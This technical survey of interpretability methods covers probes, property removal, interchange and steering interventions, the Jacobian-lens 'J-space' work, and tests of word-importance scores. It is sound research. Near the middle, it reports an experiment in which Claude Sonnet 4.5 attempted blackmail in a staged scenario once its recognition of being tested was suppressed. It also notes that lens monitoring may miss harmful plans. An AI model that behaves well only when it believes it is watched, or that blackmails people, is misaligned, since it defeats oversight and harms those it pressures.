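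Shen and colleagues predicted BERT's hidden states from fastText word vectors and a group of syntactic properties. Removing the syntactic group increased the prediction error at every layer, though removing the word vectors increased it more. They concluded that BERT encodes syntax beyond what the words alone explain. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the syntactic group included the word's position and the sentence's length as well as the word's part of speech and place in the syntactic tree. BERT adds position information directly to its input vectors, so some of the increase in error may have little to do with grammar. Shen and colleagues also warn that groups should be compared with caution, because a group's measured contribution depends on how many dimensions it has and how rich they are.

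Predicting a property from the hidden state and reconstructing the hidden state from the property can give very different results. Suppose a hidden state has two dimensions. One varies with the topic and has a variance of 100, while the other is 0.1 for past tense and −0.1 for present, with a variance of 0.01. A linear probe recovers tense perfectly, yet tense accounts for only 0.01% of the variance. In a version of wav2vec2 fine-tuned to recognise speakers, Shen and colleagues found that a probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers, but that these sounds contributed almost nothing to reconstructing the hidden states. A property that contributes little may still matter to the model. In the two-dimensional example, a later layer could multiply the tense dimension by 1,000 and base its output on it. Neither kind of probe can show whether that happens, because both are observational.

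### Claims that a probe can support

A successful probe shows that a particular kind of classifier, trained on a particular amount of labelled data, can predict the property from the hidden states. Sometimes that is enough. If a company shares text vectors and a classifier can recover the writers' identities from them, the vectors leak personal information, whether or not the model that produced them uses it. A privacy test should use the strongest probe available, because an attacker has no reason to use a weaker one. Engineers deciding whether to build a new classifier on frozen hidden states also need to know whether the property can be predicted, but they should probe with the kind of classifier they intend to use.

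A claim about how the model organises language needs a simple probe and a comparison. For example, others can check the claim that a linear probe gains 0.20 bits per word about part of speech from ELMo's second contextual layer, beyond what the fixed word vectors provide.

Comparisons between differently trained models, such as one with a gradient penalty and one without, need further care. The gradient penalty might make individual words harder to tell apart, which would lower the accuracy of a probe that relies on word identity and raise its selectivity, even if the model represents grammar in the same way. The scale of the hidden states can also matter. If one model's hidden states are ten times smaller, a linear probe needs weights ten times larger to make the same predictions, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights will do worse on that model because of scale alone. Rescaling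 both sets of hidden states to the same variance removes the scale problem, and giving both probes the word vector as an extra input reduces the word-identity problem.

Whether a model relies on the property is a separate question. Amnesic probing, for instance, tests this by removing the decodable information and checking whether the model's output changes.

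## Whether the model uses what the representation encodes

To test whether a model uses a property it encodes, researchers usually intervene by removing the property, replacing its value with the value from another text, or steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden state. Subject-verb agreement is a convenient test case because a language model needs the subject's grammatical number to continue "The key near the cabinets" with "is" rather than "are".

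### Removing a property

Suppose a linear probe can tell singular from plural subjects using a direction $w$ in the hidden state $h$. Removal subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

Suppose $w=(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, and $h=(2,1)$. Then $w\cdot h=2$, so the new state is $h'=(0.8, -0.6)$. Its product with $w$ is zero, as is that of every other state after removal, so this probe can no longer distinguish singular from plural. The model then finishes its computation from $h'$. If it makes many more agreement errors than before, it may have relied on the number information encoded along $w$.

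One projection rarely removes a property completely, because a new probe may find it along another direction. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) therefore trained a linear probe on BERT's hidden states, projected out the probe's directions, and repeated both steps on what was left until linear probes could no longer find the property. It then measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting words.

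Deleting almost anything from a representation damages a model's predictions, so the damage from removing a property needs to be compared with the damage from random deletions. A probe for 45 part-of-speech tags can use up to 45 directions, so ten rounds of removal could delete 450 of BERT's 768 dimensions. BERT would probably predict badly after losing 450 random directions too. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed an equal number of random directions, and attributed to the property only the damage beyond what the random removal caused. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with the property's importance for word prediction.

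Removing a property can also remove something else, and comparing the result with the removal of random directions does not protect against this error. If plural subjects in the probe's training sentences are mostly people and singular ones mostly objects, $w$ will mix number with the difference between people and objects. Removing $w$ then harms predictions that depend on that difference, and removing a random direction is unlikely to do the same. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the removed property back as an extra input and retraining the later layers. If BERT had lost only that property, its predictions should recover. LEACE (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) reduces the risk by computing the smallest change to the representation that stops every linear classifier from predicting the property.

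Removing grammatical number at one position and layer may have no effect even if the model uses number. The model may encode number at several positions and layers, and attention can copy it back from a position that the researcher did not edit.

### When a probe's favourite features change little

A probe's direction can combine features that the model uses with features that it does not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated the two kinds of feature for a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. They told the model to judge factual statements deceptively and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". Removing the probe's whole direction at one layer changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model relied on that direction to some extent.

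They then used an SAE to break the hidden state into features and removed 16 features at a time. One ranking ordered the features by how well their directions aligned with the probe. Another ordered them by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False".

| Features removed (16 in each case) | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
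| High in both the alignment and gradient rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features best aligned with the probe changed half as many answers as removing the features that ranked high on both lists, although it shifted the probe's output three times as much. The size of the intervention does not explain the smaller effect on answers, because removing the aligned features took away more of the hidden state's length (13.9%, compared with 5.7%).

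The top row of the table supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. A feature's contribution to the probe's output is its activation times its alignment with the probe, so a well-aligned feature contributes little when it is barely active. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 adds 1.5. When Tiwari and colleagues took activation into account, removing 16 features chosen to reproduce the probe's output changed nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction. The probe was therefore a reasonable guide to what the model used, but its weights alone were a poor one. Gradients alone did no better, probably because they describe the effect of a tiny change, and removing a feature is a large one.

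The features high in both rankings evidently push the model towards answering "True", whether or not that is correct, so it would also be a mistake to call them the model's sense of truth. In a run on 800 statements, removing them changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The experiment covers one model, one layer and one SAE, so the percentages may be quite different elsewhere.

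### Exchanging a value between two texts

Removal sets the product with $w$ to zero, a value that ordinary texts may never produce. An exchange takes its value from a real text instead. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used exchanges to test whether a network computes its answer in the same way as a simple algorithm that the researcher writes down. For agreement, the algorithm might find the number of the subject, store it, and output "is" for singular or "are" for plural. The test then runs as follows:

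1. Choose a recipient text, "The key near the cabinet", and a donor text, "The keys near the cabinet". The model continues the recipient with "is" and the donor with "are".
2. Run the model on both texts and save the hidden states at the last word.
3. Run the recipient again, but replace the part of its hidden state that supposedly stores the subject's number with the same part of the donor's.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction. The stored number is now plural, so the model should write "are".
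5. Repeat this for many pairs and report how often the prediction is correct.

If the supposed location of number is a direction $u$ of length 1, the exchange in step 3 is

$$h' = h_{\text{recipient}} + \bigl(u\cdot(h_{\text{donor}}-h_{\text{recipient}})\bigr)\,u.$$

Copying the entire state would carry over everything else the model had computed about the donor, so a changed verb would be weak evidence of where grammatical number is encoded.

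The pairs have to include some for which the algorithm predicts no change. With the donor "The key near the cabinets", the subject is still singular, so the model should keep writing "is". If it switches to "are", the exchanged part probably encodes whether the nearest noun is singular or plural, and a different algorithm would describe the model better. Geiger and colleagues later developed distributed alignment search, which trains the direction until exchanges produce the predicted outputs.

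RAVEL, a benchmark by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), turns this demand for precision into two scores. Suppose a researcher claims to know where a model stores a city's country. If the researcher copies that part of the representation from Tokyo, the donor, to Paris, the model should answer that Paris is in Japan but still answer that it is in Europe when asked about its continent. The Cause score is the share of questions about the target attribute that get the donor's answer. The Isolate score is the share of questions about other attributes whose answers stay the same, and the overall score is the average of the two.

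The average is hard to interpret without the separate Cause and Isolate scores. Copying Tokyo's entire state would score close to 1 on Cause and close to 0 on Isolate, and changing nothing would do the opposite, but both would average about 0.5. On Llama 2 7B, the best method was a version of distributed alignment search trained on both requirements at once. SAEs have done less well on this kind of test. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) found that SAEs for GPT-2 small performed poorly at changing a city's country and continent separately.

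A researcher can pick the right location and still get a low Isolate score. If a model computes the continent from the country in its later layers, correctly changing the country would change the continent too. The test is fairer when the model cannot compute either attribute from the other.

### Steering and the problem of strength

Steering needs no donor text. The researcher chooses a direction $v$, perhaps the average state for plural subjects minus the average for singular ones, and adds it with a strength $\alpha$:

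$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Steering with $\alpha=1$ turns an average singular state into an average plural one. At $\alpha=10$, the result is far outside what the model encounters in ordinary use, so a change in the output may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Even at moderate strength, steering shows only that later layers respond to the direction, and they may ordinarily get the subject's number from somewhere else.

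Strength also complicates comparisons. If one method's direction changes more answers than another's, it may simply have changed the hidden state more. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, studied what happens when researchers try to equalise strength. They exchanged groups of SAE features between sentences with singular and plural subjects by adding

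$$v = D_G\,(z_{\text{donor}}-z_{\text{recipient}})_G,$$

where $z$ holds the feature values for each sentence, $G$ is the chosen group and $D_G$ contains the directions of its features. Different sets of feature values can reconstruct a hidden state about equally well. They therefore compared the change computed from the SAE's own values with the change computed from values refitted by least squares.

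To compare the two changes at equal strength, they rescaled the refitted one in two ways. One version matched the original's length. The other matched its overall effect on the model's next-word probabilities, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. On 304 new inputs to Llama 3.1 8B, the original change made the donor's verb more likely than the recipient's in 175 cases. At equal length, the refitted change failed to do this in 11 of those cases but succeeded in one where the original had failed. At equal KL divergence, both changes favored the same verb on every input.

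Matching the two changes by their effect on the output could make agreement in the output almost inevitable. Zhang and colleagues tested this by leaving "is" and "are" out of the KL calculation. The average gap between the changes' effects on the verb preference rose only from 0.021 to 0.029 logits (the units of the model's raw scores), compared with 0.181 when the changes were matched by length instead. But the result did not hold for sentences that continue with "himself" or "herself". On the 24 inputs where all the controls succeeded, adjusting the length separately at each position gave the closest agreement.

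These results show that the choice of control can determine whether two interventions seem equivalent. Anyone who reports that one direction affects behaviour more than another should therefore say what they held equal, and preferably try more than one control. The results do not rank interpretability methods, and a change is not correct just because it agrees with the SAE's own values.

### Pathways that are normally inactive

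Exchanging part of a hidden state between two texts can produce the predicted output through a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text. Suppose a hidden state has two dimensions. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later component reads it, because the model passes grammatical number to the verb through another position. The second is 0 for every ordinary text, but later layers would write "are" if it were positive. Exchanging either dimension alone has no effect, because nothing reads the first and the second is 0 in both texts.

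Next, we exchange along the diagonal direction $u=(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The singular recipient is at $(-1,0)$ and the plural donor is at $(1,0)$, so their difference is $(2,0)$, whose dot product with $u$ is $\sqrt{2}$. Adding $\sqrt{2}\,u=(1,1)$ moves the recipient to $(0,1)$. The second dimension is now positive, and the model writes "are". The exchange succeeds even though the model does not get grammatical number from this hidden state in ordinary use.

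Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* and gave examples in which GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the right name or recall a fact. One way to detect the problem is to remove from $u$ any part that later components cannot read, then repeat the exchange. In the example, this leaves only the second dimension, and the effect disappears.

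Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under it. They attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is largely about how often the problem occurs and what to call it. The two-dimensional example shows that it can occur. The risk is greatest when a researcher has trained a direction to make exchanges succeed.

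### Maps that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search looks for the stored value along directions in the hidden state, but a network might encode it in a more complicated way. To account for this, one can use a nonlinear map $\phi$ to turn the hidden state into new coordinates, exchange one of them, and turn the result back into a hidden state with $\phi^{-1}$. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on $\phi$, one can match any network to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions.

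This is because a flexible enough map, much like a large probe, can identify each text from its hidden state and assign it whatever value the algorithm requires. After the exchange, the inverse map can select a hidden state that leads to the desired output. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues achieved 100% accuracy on exchanges in language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

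They concluded that a successful exchange means little without an assumption about how models encode information. Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps is one such assumption. It makes the test much harder to pass, but other evidence about the network has to justify it. A researcher can also fit $\phi$ on some words and test it on others, and can repeat the procedure on a randomised network, as with SAE labels.

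### Testing a claim about silent reasoning

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) argues that Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, has a small set of representations that the models can put into words and that also play a causal role in reasoning steps the models never write down.

To find these representations, they calculate one direction for every token in the vocabulary. They start with the derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to the state at an earlier layer $\ell$, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

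$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $t$ is a position in the text and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final hidden states into token scores gives the direction for each token. Moving a hidden state along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later. This method is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a matrix of derivatives. A hidden state's J-space component is the part that about 25 of these directions can reproduce, and it never accounts for more than 10% of the variance.

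Their main test is an exchange. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to think of a spider, and the lens finds "spider" in the middle layers although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. They put the directions for "spider" and "ant" side by side in a matrix $V$, compute the state's two coordinates $c=V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and swap them:

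$$h' = h + V\bigl(\mathrm{swap}(c)-c\bigr).$$

For example, swapping coordinates of 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant" gives 0.5 for "spider" and 3 for "ant", and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The model then answers 6 instead of 8. Over 50 such questions, the swap made the new answer the most likely one in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

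Gurnee and colleagues also ran several tests of other explanations for these results:

| Alternative explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8". | Swap the answers' directions instead, at various depths. | Swapping the intermediate concept takes effect about 17% earlier in the network. |
| Any representation of the concept would work as well. | Build each concept's vector without the lens, then swap only its J-space component or only the rest (90 questions). | 61% of answers change with the J-space component, 28% with the rest. |
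| The rest of the vector has its own route to the answer. | Swap the rest while holding the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. | 6% of answers change. |
| The J-space component only makes a stronger change. | Give both parts equal length, in a task where the model names something it has thought of. | The new item reaches the top five in 59% of trials with the J-space component, 5% with the rest. |

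The separately built vectors provide the strongest evidence, because the J-space component accounted for only about 10% to 15% of their variance but produced most of the effect. The drop from 28% to 6% is harder to interpret. Holding the coordinates at their original values also keeps the original concept active, which favours the original answer and may explain some of the drop. Success on the naming task is less surprising, because the method selects directions for their effect on what the model writes.

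The swaps also avoid the two problems with trained directions. A dimension that no later component uses has a derivative of zero, so it contributes nothing to the lens directions. The illusion in the two-dimensional example therefore could not arise in that form. The directions come from ordinary text rather than from the reasoning questions, so nobody fitted them to the result. A pathway could still be active in most texts but inactive in a particular question.

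To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first work out the country, or it might combine a general sense of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considered the second explanation in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. If it were right, swapping France for another country should be about as effective as swapping Paris for another capital. In the relevant layers of Claude, swapping the intermediate concept was much more effective, which counts against this explanation. Nanda replicated the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but found that the two swaps were comparably effective on some prompts. He was convinced that such models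 store intermediate steps in this way, but not of every detail in the original paper.

A model can use a decodable representation for some tasks but not others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" in its hidden states. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo. It still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Across eight passages, the lens found the language's name about equally often in every task, but the swap reliably changed only the answers to questions about the language. The model must therefore use some other representation of Spanish to write it.

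They also removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was already likely to write next. Removal over a wide enough range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely reduced it on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. On mathematical word problems, removal did much less harm when the model could write out its steps, as one would expect if it otherwise had to keep them in the hidden states. In a separate experiment, removal made the models' descriptions of experience more mechanical, while random changes of the same size had little effect.

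The same method can help test whether a model behaves safely because it recognises a test. In a staged scenario that gives the model a chance to blackmail an executive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said in 71% of runs that it was probably being tested, and it never attempted blackmail. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. This suggests that recognising the test was one reason for its good behaviour, though it still refrained from blackmail in over 90% of runs. Nanda warns that removal with the lens will be noisy, because each direction only approximates the concept the model uses. Removing a direction may leave some of the concept in place and disturb something else.

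The evidence is weaker for concepts that the lens does not pick up clearly. In a test that applied the same swaps to 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or language, 76 of 192 swaps produced the intended answer, and 101 did so at double strength. Swaps failed more often where the lens had found little of the original concept, and swaps of number words did especially badly. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them along directions that do not match the number words. The lens also has no single direction for a concept such as "prompt injection", which takes more than one token to write. As with SAE features, a word's absence from the lens is weak evidence that the concept is missing. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space would catch every harmful plan.

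## Whether word-importance scores reflect the model's computation

Text studies that link robustness to interpretability mostly measure explanations of single predictions, not the content of representations. For example, Yoo and Qi (2021) trained text classifiers on adversarial inputs (inputs altered to make a model err), explained their predictions with word-importance scores, and compared the models' interpretability by how well those scores did on a deletion test. If the deletion test works, this comparison is evidence about faithfulness, meaning whether the scores reflect the model's computation, but it doesn't measure nameability or decodability.

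### Three ways to score a word

The simplest method uses the gradient. Let $x_i$ be the input vector of word $i$ and $f(x)$ the model's score for the label it chose. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f(x)$ contains one derivative for every dimension of the vector, so a researcher has to combine hundreds of numbers into one. A common choice is the L2 norm, which is the gradient's length:

$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert_2 .$$

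The length of the gradient with respect to a word's vector measures how strongly the output responds to a small shift in that vector. Because the length is never negative, it cannot distinguish words that support the label from words that count against it. Averaging the derivatives keeps a sign, but positive and negative derivatives can cancel. For example, a gradient of (3, −3) has an average of 0, although its length is about 4.2.

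Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the word's own vector, $s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x)\cdot x_i$. This estimates what the word adds compared with a vector of zeros, on the assumption that the gradient stays the same all the way to zero. Integrated gradients drops that assumption. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $b$, a neutral input such as all zeros, to the actual text:

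$$s_i = (x_i - b_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

The scores then add up to $f(x)-f(b)$, the difference between the model's output for the text and for the baseline.

The two-word review "Very good" illustrates how the methods differ. Suppose each word's vector is a single number, $u=1$ for "very" and $w=3$ for "good", and the model's score for "positive" is $f = w(1+u)$, so "very" amplifies "good". The score is 6, and its derivative is $w=3$ with respect to $u$ and $1+u=2$ with respect to $w$.

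| Method | "Very" | "Good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 | 6 |

These results are all correct. A small change to "very" affects the score most, so the gradient ranks it first. Setting "good" to zero would lower the score by 6 points, and setting "very" to zero would lower it by 3. In this model, gradient times input gives exactly these values. They add up to more than the whole score because removing either word also removes the amplification. Integrated gradients splits the amplification equally between the two words. Real models produce similar conflicts. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) reports a BERT sentiment prediction in which "eastwood" was the most important word by gradient norm and the least important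 by gradient times input.

### Testing scores by deleting words

If the scores are accurate, deleting the highest-scoring words should change the prediction more than deleting others. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, based two measures on this idea. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted label, $r$ the $k$ most important words, and $x\setminus r$ the text without them. Then

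$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x\setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r).$$

Good scores have high comprehensiveness, because the prediction suffers without the important words, and low sufficiency, because those words alone nearly preserve it.

Both depend on the choice of $k$. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) reduces this dependence by deleting one word after another, up to $L$ words, and averaging the drops:

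$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\bigl[p(x) - p(x\setminus r_k)\bigr],$$

where $r_k$ is the set of the $k$ most important words. The researcher then averages the result over all texts. Fidelity, the score on which Crothers and colleagues found BERT and RoBERTa so far apart, uses the label instead of the probability. It is one minus the average share of words that the researcher has to mask, in order of importance, before the label changes.

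Suppose a classifier gives "A truly wonderful little film" a probability of 0.95 for "positive", and an importance method ranks "wonderful" first, "truly" second and "little" third. Masking them in that order lowers the probability to 0.60, then to 0.40, then raises it to 0.45. With only "truly wonderful" left, the probability is 0.90.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, two words | 0.95 − 0.40 | 0.55 |
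| Sufficiency, two words | 0.95 − 0.90 | 0.05 |
| AOPC, up to three words | (0.35 + 0.55 + 0.50) / 4 | 0.35 |
| Fidelity | 1 − 2/5, as the label changes after two of five words | 0.60 |

Masking any two words of a five-word text might produce numbers about as good as these. The null comparison is to mask words in random order and measure how much further the probability falls when words are masked in order of importance score.

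Papers also use the same names for different quantities. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), sufficiency is how often the important words alone reproduce the label, so higher is better. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) treats high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness as better, the reverse of ERASER on both measures. Comparing published figures therefore requires checking their formulas first.

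### Texts unlike anything in training

The main fault of deletion tests is that a classifier's training data usually include few or no texts with half the words missing. A change in its output may therefore mean that the deleted words mattered or only that the input was unlike the training data.

Crothers and colleagues took the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" from a film review and masked its words one at a time, replacing each with a placeholder for unknown words. They started with the words that integrated gradients ranked as most important. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability of "positive" to 71.7%. The probability then rose to 86.0% when they masked the next word and to 94.8% when only "words" was left. The label never changed, so this explanation gets the lowest possible fidelity score, even though its three top-ranked words are the ones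 most people would choose. In short reviews like this one, masking just two words moved the classifier's internal vectors well away from those of ordinary texts.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) gives more direct evidence of a problem with masking. When every word was masked, ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers did worse than a rule that always picks the most common label. A model that treated the masks as missing information would at least have matched that rule. This problem is especially likely to affect sufficiency scores, because keeping the top 10% of words means masking the other 90%.

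Researchers working with large language models have mostly adopted or adapted these measures. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies comprehensiveness and sufficiency to language models from which some attention layers have been pruned, using between 10% and 50% of the words. *Noiser* (2025) uses a softer version that masks part of each word's vector, in proportion to the word's importance, instead of deleting whole words. This version uses all the scores rather than only the top few, but partly masked vectors do not occur in ordinary text either.

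Deletion tests can also underestimate a sentence's importance when the model generates text. *Sentence-Level Attribution* removes the supposedly important sentences from a prompt and checks whether the model still produces a statement with the same content. Removal had a limited effect for every importance method, because the model could write plausible text from memory. If a prompt contains a biography of a famous physicist, a model may state her birthplace correctly even without the sentence that mentions it. The test would then count that sentence as unimportant, although the model may have relied on it when it was there.

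*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated kind of intervention to within a stated tolerance and the model's training included inputs altered in that way. By this standard, most deletion tests on ordinary language models are invalid, even when the scores look good. There is also little evidence on how faithfulness measures behave when the training data contain no signal to learn. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) applies them to models trained on data without any class signal and describes their use on poorly performing models as under-researched.

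### Removing words and retraining

One remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR removes the inputs scored as most important from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each importance method and each amount removed, to average out the randomness of training. Since the new model was trained on examples with gaps, a fall in accuracy means that the removed inputs held information missing from the rest.

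The importance scores may be right even if accuracy does not fall. Suppose every positive review contains both "great" and "wonderful". A model can rely entirely on "great", but if that word is removed, a new model will learn to use "wonderful" and do just as well. Recursive ROAR, which Madsen and others introduced in 2022, addresses this by removing a small share of the words, retraining, recalculating the scores for the new model, and repeating. "Wonderful" becomes important in the second round and is removed too.

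Madsen and colleagues note that repeated training still takes a lot of computation, and that the results describe the retrained models rather than the one in use. They add that the procedure leaks the correct label, because the scores used to choose which words to remove depend on it. If the gaps tend to fall in different places in positive and negative reviews, a new model can learn to infer the label from them, and its accuracy stays high even though the scores correctly identified the important words. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR also persistently favours blurry importance maps.

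### Planting words of known importance

Bastings and colleagues avoided deletion by creating models for which they knew the right answer. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Take a real dataset, such as film reviews, and add new words to the vocabulary that occur nowhere in it.
2. Enlarge the dataset by 20% with copies of real texts that contain the new words in random places. A simple rule based on the new words sets the label, whatever the rest of the text says.
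3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both on texts that all contain the planted words. The first type of model got at least 99.7% right in every case and the second got 50%, which is chance. The planted words must therefore determine the first model's answers.
5. Rank the words of each text by importance and calculate precision, the share of the top $k$ places that planted words occupy, where $k$ is the number of planted words in the rule.

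Bastings and colleagues planted words in three datasets and tested three rules for how those words determine the label. In the simplest rule, one planted word decides the label. In the second, that word counts only when another planted word is present, and in the third, the order of two planted words decides. They applied each rule to each dataset, giving nine tests, and compared BERT with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. They also included LIME, which masks many random subsets of the words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions.

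| Method | Precision on BERT, nine tests | Precision on LSTM, nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.37 to 1.00 |
| Gradient, average over dimensions | 0.34 to 0.46 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 to 0.59 | 0.35 to 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 0.29 to 0.59 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked copies | 0.59 to 1.00 | 0.66 to 1.00 |

On BERT, the gradient norm found nearly all the planted words, although others had dismissed it because it has no sign. Averaging the same gradients over dimensions instead gave poor results. On the LSTM, the gradient norm scored about 0.5 in all six tests with two-word rules, so on average it put only one of the two words in the top two places. Integrated gradients did better on BERT when its baseline was the mask token's vector, scoring between 0.47 and 0.99, but it still did worse than the gradient norm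 overall. The results therefore depend on the network, the rule and details that papers often leave out.

These planted-word results are the most direct evidence available that an importance method can find what a model relies on, but they cover a narrow case. The planted words alone decide the label, whereas the evidence in a real review may be spread over a dozen words. Every result also comes from a single training run. A method that fails to find a planted word is unlikely to find subtler evidence, but a method that succeeds may still miss it.

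*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) tests importance scores for models that predict the next word, using grammar instead of planted words. When a model correctly expects a plural verb, a plural noun before the verb should score higher than every singular noun before the verb. On newspaper sentences with a transformer, gradient times input met this condition 55% of the time, as often as random scores did. Integrated gradients met it 74% of the time, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, met it 85% of the time. Ding and Koehn call this a test of plausibility, because a model could get the verb right from some other cue, and an accurate explanation would then fail the test.

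### Training a model to accept masks

Madsen and colleagues kept the test but changed how they fine-tuned RoBERTa. They left half of each batch of texts intact and masked words in the other half, choosing the masking rate for each text at random between 0% and 100%. Accuracy on unmasked text did not suffer on any of 16 datasets, and with every word masked, the models did about as well as always picking the most common label. In a statistical test of the hidden states, masked texts generally looked like the training data, which they had not after ordinary fine-tuning. However, such a test can't prove that there is no difference.

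They then masked the most important words step by step, recalculating the scores each time as in recursive ROAR but without retraining, and compared the fall in accuracy with random masking. If $a_{\text{rand}}(t)$ and $a_{\text{imp}}(t)$ are the accuracies after masking a share $t$ of the words at random or by importance, and $a_{\text{all}}$ is the accuracy with every word masked, their score is

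$$\frac{\sum_t \bigl[a_{\text{rand}}(t) - a_{\text{imp}}(t)\bigr]}{\sum_t \bigl[a_{\text{rand}}(t) - a_{\text{all}}\bigr]} .$$

For example, if accuracy at some step is 80% with random masking, 65% with masking by importance and 50% with everything masked, masking by importance produces half of the possible drop from the random baseline. A negative total means that the importance scores did worse than random.

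| Method | Score on SST-2 film reviews |
|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 40% |
| Gradient times input, with sign | −12% |
| Gradient times input, without sign | 24% |
| Integrated gradients, with sign | 106% |
| Integrated gradients, without sign | 45% |
| Masking one word at a time, with sign | 171% |
| Searching for the most damaging order of masks | 187% |

Scores can exceed 100% because methods that give words signed scores can remove the words that support the correct label and leave the rest. The remaining words then push the model towards the wrong label, and accuracy falls below what it would be with no words at all. This also helps explain why the gradient norm does very well with planted words but only moderately well here. In the planted-word test, the important words always support the label, so ignoring the sign does no harm. Among the methods without a sign, the gradient norm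 scores close to integrated gradients.

The two best methods choose words by masking them and observing the result, and the test evaluates the methods the same way. Their lead shows that they predict the effect of masking well, but it doesn't show that they would predict the effect of replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful". The approach works only for models trained this way, and Madsen and colleagues tested only masked language models such as RoBERTa, leaving models that generate text to future work.

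### Randomising the model

An explanation of what a model has learned should change when the model loses that learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests this with two null comparisons for image classifiers, where each pixel gets an importance score. The first replaces the model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. The second trains a new model on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, though its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. Both compare the resulting importance maps with those of the original model.

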